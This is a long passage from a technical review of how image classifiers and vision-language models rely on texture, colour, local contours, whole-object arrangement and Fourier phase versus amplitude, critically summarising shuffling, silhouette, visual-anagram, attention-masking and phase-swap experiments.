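The following estimate is this report's own calculation and not one from Burgert and colleagues. Take a window 33 pixels wide, the largest size that BagNets use. Along one side of the image, it can start at 224 − 33 + 1 = 192 positions. It fits inside a 37-pixel piece at only 37 − 33 + 1 = 5 positions, which makes 30 over six pieces. In two dimensions, the share of windows that lie within a single piece is

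$$\left(\frac{6 \times 5}{192}\right)^2 \approx 2.4\%$$

With a 3-by-3 grid, the pieces are about 74 pixels wide and the window fits at 42 positions in each, so the share is

$$\left(\frac{3 \times 42}{192}\right)^2 \approx 43\%$$

The same calculation for smaller windows gives:

| Window width | Unbroken after 3-by-3 shuffle | Unbroken after 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 84% | 65% |
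| 17 pixels | 70% | 37% |
| 33 pixels | 43% | 2% |

The fine shuffle therefore leaves most fine texture intact, such as short fur, but puts a seam through nearly every sample of coarse texture, such as the large spots on a leopard. For example, a BagNet with 33-pixel windows by design does not use the arrangement of its windows, but the fine shuffle would alter 98% of them. If the model's accuracy collapsed, the test would indicate strong reliance on local shape, even if the windows had contained only texture.

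The texture score of 1.00 doesn't rule this out. It measures variation in windows 11 pixels wide, most of which stay whole inside a 37-pixel piece. The two measures it is based on also cannot exceed 1, so they would not show any extra detail that the seams add.

However, the calculation exaggerates the damage, because a window with a seam near its edge still shows most of its pattern. Burgert and colleagues also found that zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes least affected by the fine shuffle. These all have distinctive textures, so the shuffle must leave a good deal of usable texture in at least some classes.

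Earlier researchers used shuffling for the opposite purpose. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as a way to destroy shape while keeping local texture, as long as the pieces aren't too small. Ordinary networks stayed confident on the shuffled images, which the paper takes as a sign that they are biased towards texture. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) interprets a large drop in performance after shuffling as reliance on global structure. Shuffling has therefore been used as evidence about texture, global structure and local shape, and the reasonable interpretation depends largely on the size of the pieces.

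The seams between the pieces of a shuffled image also do harm by themselves. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew these seams as two-pixel-wide lines over the unshuffled original.

| Network | Grid | Lines only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 8 by 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91% | 35% |

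They correctly conclude that seams alone don't explain the results. But on the 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone caused about half of the total loss for the standard ResNet-50 and about two thirds for the modern one. The lines also interrupt some contours, so not all of the loss they caused is an artifact.

The safest conclusion is that the standard ResNet-50 needs intact regions more than about 37 pixels wide. It could be using contours in those regions, coarse texture or both, and shuffling the image can't show which.

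### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a fall in accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on a cue and on how much useful information the manipulation destroyed. They tried to hold the amount of information destroyed constant.

To do so, they described each image with a fixed set of measurements of fine and coarse detail in 21 regions, without using a neural network. From the unaltered images, they worked out which combinations of these measurements best separate the 16 classes. They then computed $J$, the spread between classes divided by the spread within classes, before and after each manipulation:

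$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 4 to 3, for example, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.25. By this measure, two manipulations with the same SDI do equal damage to the differences between classes.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur. To weaken shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly and leaves no seams. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

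The reversal may come more from the new manipulations than from the matching. In a pilot test before any matching, with one setting per manipulation, ResNet-50 kept only 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, and three of the other four convolutional networks also did worse under blur. Blur softens contours as well as texture, as its shape score of 0.66 indicates, while distortion leaves neighbouring parts connected. Both differences make texture look more important.

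The SDI also has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues fitted up to 512 dimensions to only 800 images, so the separation between classes in the clean images is probably inflated. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the manipulations, the dataset and the measurements used to calculate the index.

Both groups measured reliance, so the difference between preference and reliance can't explain their disagreement. Whether shape or texture appears more important depends on how the experimenter removes them, and nobody has yet found a neutral way to do that.

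### Colour in ordinary recognition

The two groups do agree about colour. Converting images to greyscale reduced accuracy less than blurring or distorting them for all ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested, and ResNet-50 kept 88% of its accuracy on greyscale images. An older experiment, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), also used 16 categories. In that experiment, greyscale lowered accuracy by 4.8% on average for three networks and by 1.9% for people.

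Colour matters more with 1,000 classes than with a few broad ones such as "car" and "dog", which come in many colours. A longer list has more pairs of classes that colour helps to separate. With 1,000 classes, the ordinary 34-layer network in *The Shape of Events* kept about 84% of its accuracy on greyscale images.

Misleading colour can be much worse than missing colour. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a version of CLIP on photographs of fruit. Accuracy was 81% on the standard test set and 51% on a set showing fruit in unusual colours. For a yellow eggplant, CLIP's predictions shifted towards other yellow things, such as lemons. The yellow adds evidence for a wrong class, whereas greyscale only removes evidence, so this is closer to a cue-conflict test than to a removal test. The researchers collected the photographs of unusually coloured fruit separately,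 so they may differ from the standard set in other ways too.

Fruit is also an extreme case because colour predicts its class so well. When *The Shape of Events* rotated all the hues in ImageNet photographs, the ordinary network's accuracy averaged 61.8% over ten angles, one of which left the image unchanged. Its accuracy in greyscale was about the same, at 62.4%.

### Medical and aerial images

If a network learns whatever separates its classes, reliance should change with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50s on five sets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Guessing is easier with fewer classes, so they rescaled the results:

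$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With ten classes, for example, a fall from 80% to 45% gives (45 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 0.5.

Networks for everyday photographs were the most sensitive to shuffling. Medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Networks for aerial images were the most sensitive to the texture filter, and their performance also dropped a lot in greyscale. This is to be expected, because fields and residential areas have no typical outline.

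Training history explains a small part of these differences. In the main comparison, the everyday-photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and aerial networks were trained from scratch. Everyday-photograph networks trained from scratch were more sensitive to texture and colour than the pretrained ones, but they still relied on local shape more than the medical and aerial networks did. Pretraining on ImageNet made the aerial networks up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour. Changing the starting point left the overall pattern in both domains much the same.

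Evidence from a very different method supports the medical result. In *Beyond Morphology*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) classified microscope images of stained tissue using only summaries of their pixel values, such as the average and spread of red, green and blue, which contain no information about position. They identified nine types of colon tissue with 74% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, and separated benign from malignant breast tissue with up to 89% accuracy. Malignant nuclei tend to contain more DNA and so absorb more of the blue-purple dye.

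The same method distinguished four subtypes of breast cancer with at most 38% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. Kheiri and colleagues explain that the subtypes stain similarly and differ mainly in how their cells are arranged. Structure can therefore be essential for one question about a slide and almost unnecessary for another.

There are two reasons for caution. The summaries include brightness, which greyscale conversion keeps, so they measure more than Burgert and colleagues mean by colour. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so a classifier may learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the disease. One result also looks wrong, because the best accuracy in separating benign from malignant at a higher magnification was 39%, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

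### A separate network for each cue

Burgert and colleagues removed cues from the images they gave to networks trained on complete photographs. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, instead trained a separate 18-layer ResNet on each cue, so each network classified the kind of image it had been trained on.

They first separated the object from its background and then made three images from it.

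1. The shape image shows the object's estimated depth at each point, with no colour or surface pattern.
2. The texture image consists of four greyscale patches from inside the object, placed side by side.
3. The colour image comes from splitting the picture into waves with a Fourier transform, shifting the waves at random and putting them back together. This destroys the shapes but keeps the strength of each wave.

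Finally, they trained a small network to combine the features from all three. To estimate how much shape contributed to class $k$, they used

$$S_s^k = \max\left(0,\ \sum \frac{\partial p^k}{\partial V_s}\,V_s\right)$$

where $V_s$ is the list of shape features and $p^k$ is the probability of the class. Each feature counts according to its size and to how strongly the probability responds to it. The formulas for texture and colour are the same.

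Ge and colleagues selected three groups of ImageNet classes that they expected people to recognise mainly by shape, texture or colour. They also showed the single-cue images to 109 people. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the network trained on that cue, then people's accuracy.

| Classes chosen for | Shape images | Texture images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (12 classes) | 90% / 90% | 84% / 49% | 71% / 17% |
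| Texture (14 classes) | 64% / 33% | 81% / 40% | 65% / 11% |
| Colour (17 classes) | 70% / 32% | 73% / 20% | 82% / 47% |

In every row, the expected cue gave the best result for both networks and people. The estimated contributions followed the same pattern, with texture contributing 65% for the texture classes and colour 70% for the colour classes. Since the researchers picked the classes by hand for this purpose, the agreement mainly shows that the method works as intended.

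Ge and colleagues also tried the method on classes they hadn't picked. Colour contributed most for a collection of bird photographs, where every class has roughly the same shape and feathers. For a collection of vehicles, shape, texture and colour contributed about equally overall. But boats depended mostly on shape, and military vehicles depended mostly on colour because they were always green.

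They describe people's performance as quite similar to the networks'. The same cues worked best for both, but their accuracy differed widely. People did as well as the network only on shape images of the shape classes. On colour images of the same classes, they scored 17%, compared with the network's 71%. The networks had trained on hundreds of such images per class and the people had not, which probably explains some of the gap.

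The colour images may also contain more than colour, because keeping the strength of each wave preserves how much fine and coarse pattern the object has. Ge and colleagues got worse results with plain colour histograms.

Even so, scores of 65% to 82% on images without recognisable shapes suggest that colour carries a fair amount of information. Converting images to greyscale lowers an ordinary network's accuracy so little because shape and texture remain, and they usually indicate the same class.

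## Local contours and the arrangement of the whole object

Shuffling small squares of an image breaks both its contours and the arrangement of its parts, so a fall in accuracy can't show which of the two a network was using. A network could learn what a camel's hump, neck and hooves look like and answer "camel" whenever it finds them, wherever they are. It would recognise an intact camel silhouette and do well on many tests of shape, even though it had no information about where the hump sits relative to the legs. This network would lack configural sensitivity, which is the ability to tell objects apart by how the same local pieces are arranged.

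Experiments since 2018 suggest that ordinary convolutional networks recognise local contours but are largely insensitive to the arrangement of the whole object. Some newer vision transformers handle both contours and arrangement well, at least on generated pictures.

### Silhouettes, outlines and glass animals

Early evidence seemed to favor shape. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to very small differences in shape. The networks could also name about 40% of black silhouettes, which is hard to explain if they use no shape at all.

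Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, asked what kind of shape information explained such results. They tested the networks AlexNet and VGG-19 on pictures that lack the object's usual surface but that people still recognise easily. The table gives the results for VGG-19, which performed better.

| Pictures | Right class among the top five answers |
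|---|---|
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 |
| The same silhouettes in red | 9 of 40 |
| The same silhouettes, white on black | 7 of 40 |
| Outlines of the same silhouettes | 3 of 40 |
| A separate set of outline drawings | 2 of 40 |
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 8 of 40 |
| Photographs of glass figurines | 2 of 20 |

VGG-19 recognised far more silhouettes than outlines, although a silhouette and its outline have the same shape. Changing the silhouettes' fill from black to red also eliminated more than half of the correct answers. For example, the network recognised a black cannon, but its top five answers for the red one included "fire engine".

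These failures are weak evidence that the network has no information about overall shape, because the pictures are so unlike its training photographs. An outline drawing is mostly blank paper, which may be why VGG-19 gave "envelope" as one of its top five answers for 19 of the 40 drawings. It may also have treated the line as a thin object, since its other answers included "hook" and "safety pin".

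VGG-19 gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class in 23 of the filled silhouettes and a lower one in 17. The shape's class had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The silhouettes are often cited as showing that texture outweighs shape, and *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* summarizes the result that way, but the overall counts were closer than that implies.

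Baker and colleagues suggest an explanation based on local contours. The claw of a hammer or the curve of a French horn is enough to identify the object. Most four-legged animals have similar local contours but differ in proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body. A network that used only local contours would therefore do better on tools and instruments than on animals. It would also make odd mistakes, as VGG-19 did when it took a bear silhouette with straightened edges for a warplane, a stretcher or a studio couch.

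### Scrambled parts and jagged edges

To test this explanation, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts, which kept most local contours but destroyed the overall shape. In another they kept the overall shape and gave it a sawtooth edge. Two groups of ten people looked at each picture for one second and wrote down what they saw.

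| | Parts rearranged | Sawtooth edge |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, right class in top five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, correct name | 28% | 92% |

The reversal is striking, but it rests on only six pictures, and the two halves of the table don't measure quite the same thing. One participant described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar, having recognised the parts and seen that they didn't form an instrument. VGG-19 has no label for "pieces of a violin", so "violin" may be the best label available.

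The sawtooth result has a different problem, which is that the new edge seems to have added evidence for a wrong class, as in a cue-conflict image. VGG-19's answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, presumably because a jagged black edge looks like curly fur. This evidence may have outweighed some information the network had about the overall shape. The experiment shows only that the overall shape was not enough to keep any of the six correct classes in the top five.

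### Frankenstein silhouettes

Baker and James Elder returned to the question in 2022 with a cleaner manipulation. They cut animal silhouettes in half along a horizontal line, flipped the bottom half from left to right and rejoined the halves to make what they called "Frankensteins". This preserves almost every stretch of contour, but the legs now face the wrong way for the head. *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (Baker, 2022) lists whole, fragmented and Frankenstein silhouettes as the three conditions.

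eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing* reports that the Frankensteins confused people but not networks. If a network gives the same answer before and after the flip, it isn't using the relation between the two halves, at least for that picture.

Doshi and colleagues object that the flip doesn't change a symmetric shape. A frog seen from directly above, for example, looks the same afterwards, so an unchanged answer isn't evidence about sensitivity to arrangement. They add that plain black silhouettes can hide subtle changes in arrangement. Both objections are fair, but they don't explain the difference between people and networks, since both were tested on the same silhouettes. If most of the shapes had been symmetric, the flip wouldn't have confused people either. A better reason for caution is that each half keeps a large, continuous piece of outline, so the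 test measures sensitivity to how the two halves fit together but provides little evidence about arrangement within each half.

Newer models are much better at using sparse contours than VGG-19 was. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) broke object outlines into fragments and removed some. People still named half the objects when only 35% of the fragments remained, while most models were barely above chance. But larger models and those trained on more data did better, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was almost indistinguishable from people. Models trained on more data also gained more from short line segments, which show the contour's direction, than from dots, which don't. This is good evidence that they join fragments into contours, but it doesn't show whether they use the arrangement of those contours.

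### Removing positions inside a network

Another line of work left the image unchanged and removed positional information from the network's features. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) found that this affected classification less and less in higher layers. On ImageNet, accuracy with features from the fifth convolutional layer fell only from 43.2% to 41.5% when the researchers kept each filter's maximum response and discarded its position.

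Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, went further by training networks with the shuffling in place. Before each of the later layers, they moved every filter's responses to new random positions each time. Most of their tests used CIFAR-100, a set of images 32 pixels wide in 100 classes. The table shows accuracy for VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers.

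| Layers shuffled | During training | During testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | 74.1% |
| Last 4 | no | yes | 23.5% |
| Last 4 | yes | yes | 74.1% |
| Last 7 | yes | yes | 71.4% |
| Last 10 | yes | yes | 57.1% |

The ordinary network depended on positions in its last four layers, since shuffling them without warning cost it two thirds of its accuracy. A network trained without those positions did just as well. Farahat and colleagues later found much the same on ImageNet. (Fan and colleagues shuffled each filter separately, so features from the same place also lost their connection to each other. Some of the fall to 23.5% probably comes from that.)

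Fan and colleagues conclude that spatial information in later layers isn't necessary for good accuracy. This is true of the layers, but it doesn't show that arrangement in the image is unnecessary. VGG-16's filter and pooling sizes imply that a feature just before the last seven layers can depend on a region 32 pixels wide, which is the full width of these images. The early layers could have encoded the arrangement before the shuffling began. A feature just before the last ten layers covers a region only about 10 pixels wide, and shuffling from there lowered accuracy by 17 points.

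On ImageNet, shuffling changed VGG-16's accuracy from 73.0% to 73.5% and ResNet-50's from 75.5% to 74.7%. These results are limited because the shuffling affected only the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and the last of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, after which ResNet-50 averages over all positions anyway.

Positions mattered more when the network had to find objects as well as name them. Fan and colleagues shuffled the positions in one layer of an object detector, and its score fell from 50% to 34%. The share of detections with the right class stayed at about 73%, but the share with the right class and a badly placed box rose from 14% to 28%.

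Early results suggested that vision transformers also depend little on how the parts of an image are arranged. A transformer processes image patches as an unordered set, and a position code added to each patch is its only information about where that patch was. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues shuffled the patches of ImageNet photographs in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) and found that DeiT transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did. A transformer trained without position codes still performed reasonably well, and shuffling reduced its accuracy less than that of transformers with them.

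The transformers performed unusually well when the shuffled squares matched their 14-by-14 grid of patches, because the shuffle then moved patches without cutting them. This makes the comparison with convolutional networks slightly unfair, because the same cuts run through the regions that their filters cover.

Naseer and colleagues also report that transformers have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks of similar size. Transformers can have this bias and still be less disturbed by losing the arrangement, because a preference for shape over texture can come from contours inside the patches, and shuffling whole patches leaves those contours intact.

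### Two animals from sixteen pieces

All these tests damage the picture or the network, and damage can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by using visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same pieces. Sixteen square pieces in a 4-by-4 grid form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures are intact, and a network can't tell which animal is present from the pieces alone.

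They made the pictures with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Let $z$ be the noisy picture at some step and $\Pi$ the rearrangement of its pieces. At each step the generator estimates the noise twice, once as if $z$ should become a wolf and once as if the rearranged picture should become an elephant. The program then puts the second estimate back in the original order and combines the two:

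$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}}(z) + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}(\Pi z)\big)$$

Removing this combined noise pushes the same pieces towards both animals at once. The prompts specified paintings with a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so that neither animal would have its own fur or skin.

There are nine animals (bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf) and 72 pairs of pictures. For each picture, the network's answer is whichever of the nine has the highest score. If pair $i$ shows animals $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ in pictures $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$, the Configural Shape Score of network $f$ is

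$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big(f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \;\text{and}\; f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 9 chance on each picture and a 1 in 81 chance on the pair, or about 1.2%.

A network scores only when it gets both pictures in a pair right. One that looked only at the pieces would give both pictures the same answer, say "wolf", so it could get half of all the pictures right and still score zero. Losing sensitivity to texture can raise a network's shape bias, but it wouldn't raise this network's score.

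Ordinary mistakes also lower the score. If a network classifies 70% of pictures correctly and its errors on the two pictures are independent, it scores 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A low score can therefore reflect trouble recognising painted animals as well as insensitivity to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can classify single anagram pictures, so the unusual style isn't the main obstacle.

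### How 86 models did

The table shows some of the 86 trained models. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, while SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learned from images paired with text, as CLIP did.

| Model | ImageNet top-1 | Pairs correct, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 41.4% | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 55.1% | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 61.3% | 4 | 5.5% |
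| ResNet-50 | not given | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | not given | 56 | 77.8% |

The best models scored nearly as high as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and chose from nine icons. With only 72 pairs, a few lucky answers could affect a score, but Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99.

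The most informative comparison is between the ordinary ViT-B/16 and SigLIP. Both cut the image into 16-pixel patches and have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to configural sensitivity. The comparison doesn't show why SigLIP does better, because the two models were trained on different images and with different objectives. The captioned web pictures used to train SigLIP probably include many more paintings of animals than ImageNet does.

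Doshi and colleagues think the main cause is training that makes a model's output for part of an image agree with something that describes the whole. DINOv2 learns to match its output for a small crop to another network's output for a large one, and a caption describes the whole picture even when the model gets only a crop. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation. In their tests, rotary position codes, which represent the offset between two patches, raised the label-trained ViT-B/16's score from 23.6% to 51.4%. A model can therefore do fairly well without captions or DINOv2's objective if it represents relative position better.

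Configural sensitivity also differs from shape bias. Across the 86 models, the two had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer all raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on the anagram score. This is consistent with these treatments reducing the influence of texture or increasing that of local contours without making the network more sensitive to how the parts fit together.

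### Could a network use the seams?

Rearranging the pieces changes which edges meet, so a network might recognise an animal from small features along the joins, such as a curve that continues from one piece to the next. Doshi and colleagues call this "border-hacking". They used BagNets as a control, because a BagNet's windows can cover a join but can't relate distant parts of the picture. All three BagNets scored near chance.

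This rules out features up to 33 pixels wide, at least of the kind BagNets learn. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, about twice the width of the largest BagNet window. A network could combine two or three neighbouring pieces into a complete head and recognise the wolf from that, without using the positions of the legs or tail. It would still be sensitive to arrangement, but only within a medium-sized part and not across the whole animal. Farahat and colleagues found networks doing much the same with a horse's head in sketches.

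The two pictures also differ slightly in content by the time a network receives them. Doshi and colleagues cropped each one from 256 to 224 pixels across, which removes about 23% of its area, all from the outer pieces, and the two versions have different pieces on the outside. The BagNets' low scores suggest that this difference matters little.

### Which connections a transformer needs

In each layer of a transformer, the patches exchange information through a process called attention, and a separate "class token" gathers the information the model uses for its answer. Researchers can block selected connections and see what changes.

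Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. They altered one block at a time in two ways:

- **Attend inside:** each patch can use only patches within one or two steps of itself, counting horizontal and vertical steps.
- **Attend outside:** each patch can use only patches further away than that.

The class token kept all its connections in both cases. The researchers then measured how much its final values differed from those in the unaltered model and how the anagram score changed.

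Blocking the distant connections substantially changed the class token and sharply reduced the score, while blocking the nearby ones had little or no effect. The distant connections mattered most in the middle blocks. Larger experiments, which altered many blocks at once in DINOv2 models of four sizes, pointed to the same region. Blocking distant connections affected the ordinary ViT-B/16 less, which is consistent with its lower score.

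This is good evidence that DINOv2 solves anagrams by exchanging information between patches that aren't close neighbours. It is weaker evidence that distance itself matters, because the two masks remove very different numbers of patches. For a patch in the middle of the image, "attend inside" leaves the 13 patches within two steps, including itself, which is about 5% of the 256 patches. "Attend outside" leaves about 95%. A fairer comparison would keep 13 randomly chosen distant patches.

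A "long-range" connection can also fit inside a single 64-pixel piece, because each patch is 14 pixels wide and a connection three steps long spans only 42 pixels. Some of the blocked connections would therefore have helped the model identify what a single piece shows rather than how the pieces are arranged.

A separate analysis by Doshi and colleagues supports the broader conclusion without blocking anything. It compared a model's internal values for pictures that share pieces but show different animals, and pictures that show the same animal in different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, shared pieces made two pictures more similar in the early layers, but by the final layers only the animal mattered. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more throughout.

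Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) add a possible mechanism in *When Models See Wholes*. They separated information about each patch's position from information about its content and followed both through the layers. In high-scoring models, position information stayed intact into deeper layers while content information took in more and more of the surroundings. That would let a model retain an ear's location while using the surroundings to identify it as a wolf's ear.

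### From anagrams to photographs

The anagrams show that some models can use arrangement when no other cue gives the right answer. In an ordinary photograph, other cues usually give the same answer, so a model may not need the arrangement.

Two results suggest that a model's ability to use the arrangement of the whole object differs from its reliance on it. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 were about equally accurate on ImageNet despite very different anagram scores, so a model can reach that accuracy with little configural sensitivity. Although models trained on captions are among the best at anagrams, CLIP lost far less accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the images. CLIP could presumably use the information that remained after shuffling.

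Doshi and colleagues found that, on more natural pictures, models with higher anagram scores tended to be more robust to noise (a correlation of 0.81) and to rely more on the object than on its background (0.76). The correlations for shape bias were weaker, at 0.62 and 0.32. But the models with high anagram scores also tend to be transformers trained on very large datasets, and the architecture and training data could improve all three abilities independently.

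Researchers could get a more direct answer by applying the attention masks to ordinary photographs. If removing the distant connections in DINOv2's middle blocks reduced its accuracy on photographs of wolves as sharply as its anagram score, those connections would be necessary for everyday recognition too, although they might carry information about fur or background as well as arrangement. If accuracy barely changed, the model would seldom need the ability that the anagrams test.

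## Phase and amplitude as measures of structure

Anyone who shuffles, filters or repaints an image has to decide where texture ends and structure begins. The Fourier transform seems to avoid that decision, because it splits any image exactly into two sets of numbers, called amplitudes and phases. If you combine the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, people nearly always see the object from the photograph that supplied the phases, and so do recent vision-language models. This result is solid, but phase also determines fine detail and the look of many textures, so the result doesn't show that phase is structure, that amplitude is texture, or that structure matters more.

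### An image as a sum of waves

Take a row of eight pixels, four bright and four dark: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. If we number the pixels from $n = 0$ to $n = 7$, the row equals an average brightness plus two waves:

$$x_n = 0.5 + 0.653\cos(45°n - 67.5°) + 0.271\cos(135°n - 22.5°)$$

The first wave goes up and down once across the row, and the second three times. A wave's amplitude is its strength, which is 0.653 for the first wave and 0.271 for the second. A wave's phase is the angle that sets where its peaks fall, which is −67.5° for the first and −22.5° for the second. At the first pixel each wave contributes 0.25, and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 gives the correct value of 1.

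The table shows what happens if we change only the phases.

| Pixels | Slow wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.653 at −67.5° | 0.271 at −22.5° |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.653 at −112.5° | 0.271 at −157.5° |
| 0.5, 1.2, 1.2, 0.5, 0.5, −0.2, −0.2, 0.5 | 0.653 at −67.5° | 0.271 at 157.5° |

In the second row, the bright block and its edges have moved one pixel to the right. The amplitudes are the same, and both waves have moved by one pixel, which is 45° for the slow wave and 135° for the fast one. In the third row, only the fast wave has moved, by half a cycle. The amplitudes are still the same, but the sharp edges are gone. An edge appears where many waves line up, so it depends on their relative phases.

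In a picture, the waves run in all directions. For the wave that repeats $u$ times across the picture and $v$ times down it, the Fourier transform gives one complex number,

$$F(u,v) = A(u,v)\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}$$

where $A$ is the amplitude and $\varphi$ the phase. Waves that repeat only a few times (low frequencies) make up the broad light and dark regions, and high frequencies supply sharp edges and fine detail. Adding all the waves back together, which is the inverse transform, returns the original picture.

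### Swapping the phases of two photographs

Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, took two photographs and built a new picture from the amplitudes of the first and the phases of the second:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(A_1\,e^{i\varphi_2}\big)$$

They also made the opposite combination. Each picture looked most like the photograph that supplied its phases. A photograph also stayed recognisable when they kept its phases and set every amplitude to 1, or to the average over a collection of unrelated images. When they kept the amplitudes and set every phase to zero, the result was unrecognisable. The results were the same for recorded sentences.

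Oppenheim and Lim suggest that phase matters because it records where features such as lines and points are. Moving an image changes its phases but not its amplitudes, as in the row of pixels. Oppenheim and Lim describe their explanations as supportive but not conclusive, and they judged the pictures by eye.

Photographs also have rather similar amplitudes. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) note in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* that amplitude typically falls roughly in proportion to 1/frequency. A photograph's amplitudes, unlike its phases, are therefore often a fair substitute for those of another photograph.

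However, amplitude can dominate phase when a texture concentrates the amplitude in a few waves, according to *Amplitude swapping* in the documentation for the software package ImagePhaseCongruency. Corduroy is probably a good example. If one wave is much stronger than all the others, the picture is mostly stripes, and changing the phase only slides them sideways.

### Phase against amplitude in vision-language models

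Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, turned the phase swap into a cue-conflict test. They used photographs of 16 kinds of object, including cats, clocks and broccoli. There are 16 × 15 = 240 ways to assign one class to the phases and another to the amplitudes, and seven images of each gave 1,680 test images. They built six other conflicts too, such as left half against right half and object against overlaid text. All but one of these also had 1,680 images. (The exception was a three-way colour test.)

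The models answered a neutral question about which of all 16 classes best described the image. People saw the same images in mobile apps on their own devices and chose from eight classes. Each image received ten human answers. As with shape bias, the percentages leave out answers that match neither cue.

| | Phase | Amplitude | Amplitude, when the prompt asks for it | Low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
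| People | 97.4% | 2.6% | not tested | 79.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 99.4% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 42.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 44.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 99.7% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 55.8% |

None of the 15 models in the study fell below 98.7% for phase. The result held when Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the photographs with generated pictures of objects on a white background, and when they reworded the question.

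They then used another language model to search for prompts that would make the models answer by amplitude. Some prompts asked about overall colour and texture, and others described the Fourier transform explicitly. On average, amplitude answers rose from 0.3% to 2.2% of all answers, while answers that matched neither object rose from 4.1% to 28.6%, so the prompts mostly made the models guess wrong. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-4B, which reached 13.0% by the measure used in the table. The same kind of search found prompts that made models name the left half, the right half or the overlaid text almost every time, so the models could follow instructions about cues they recognised.

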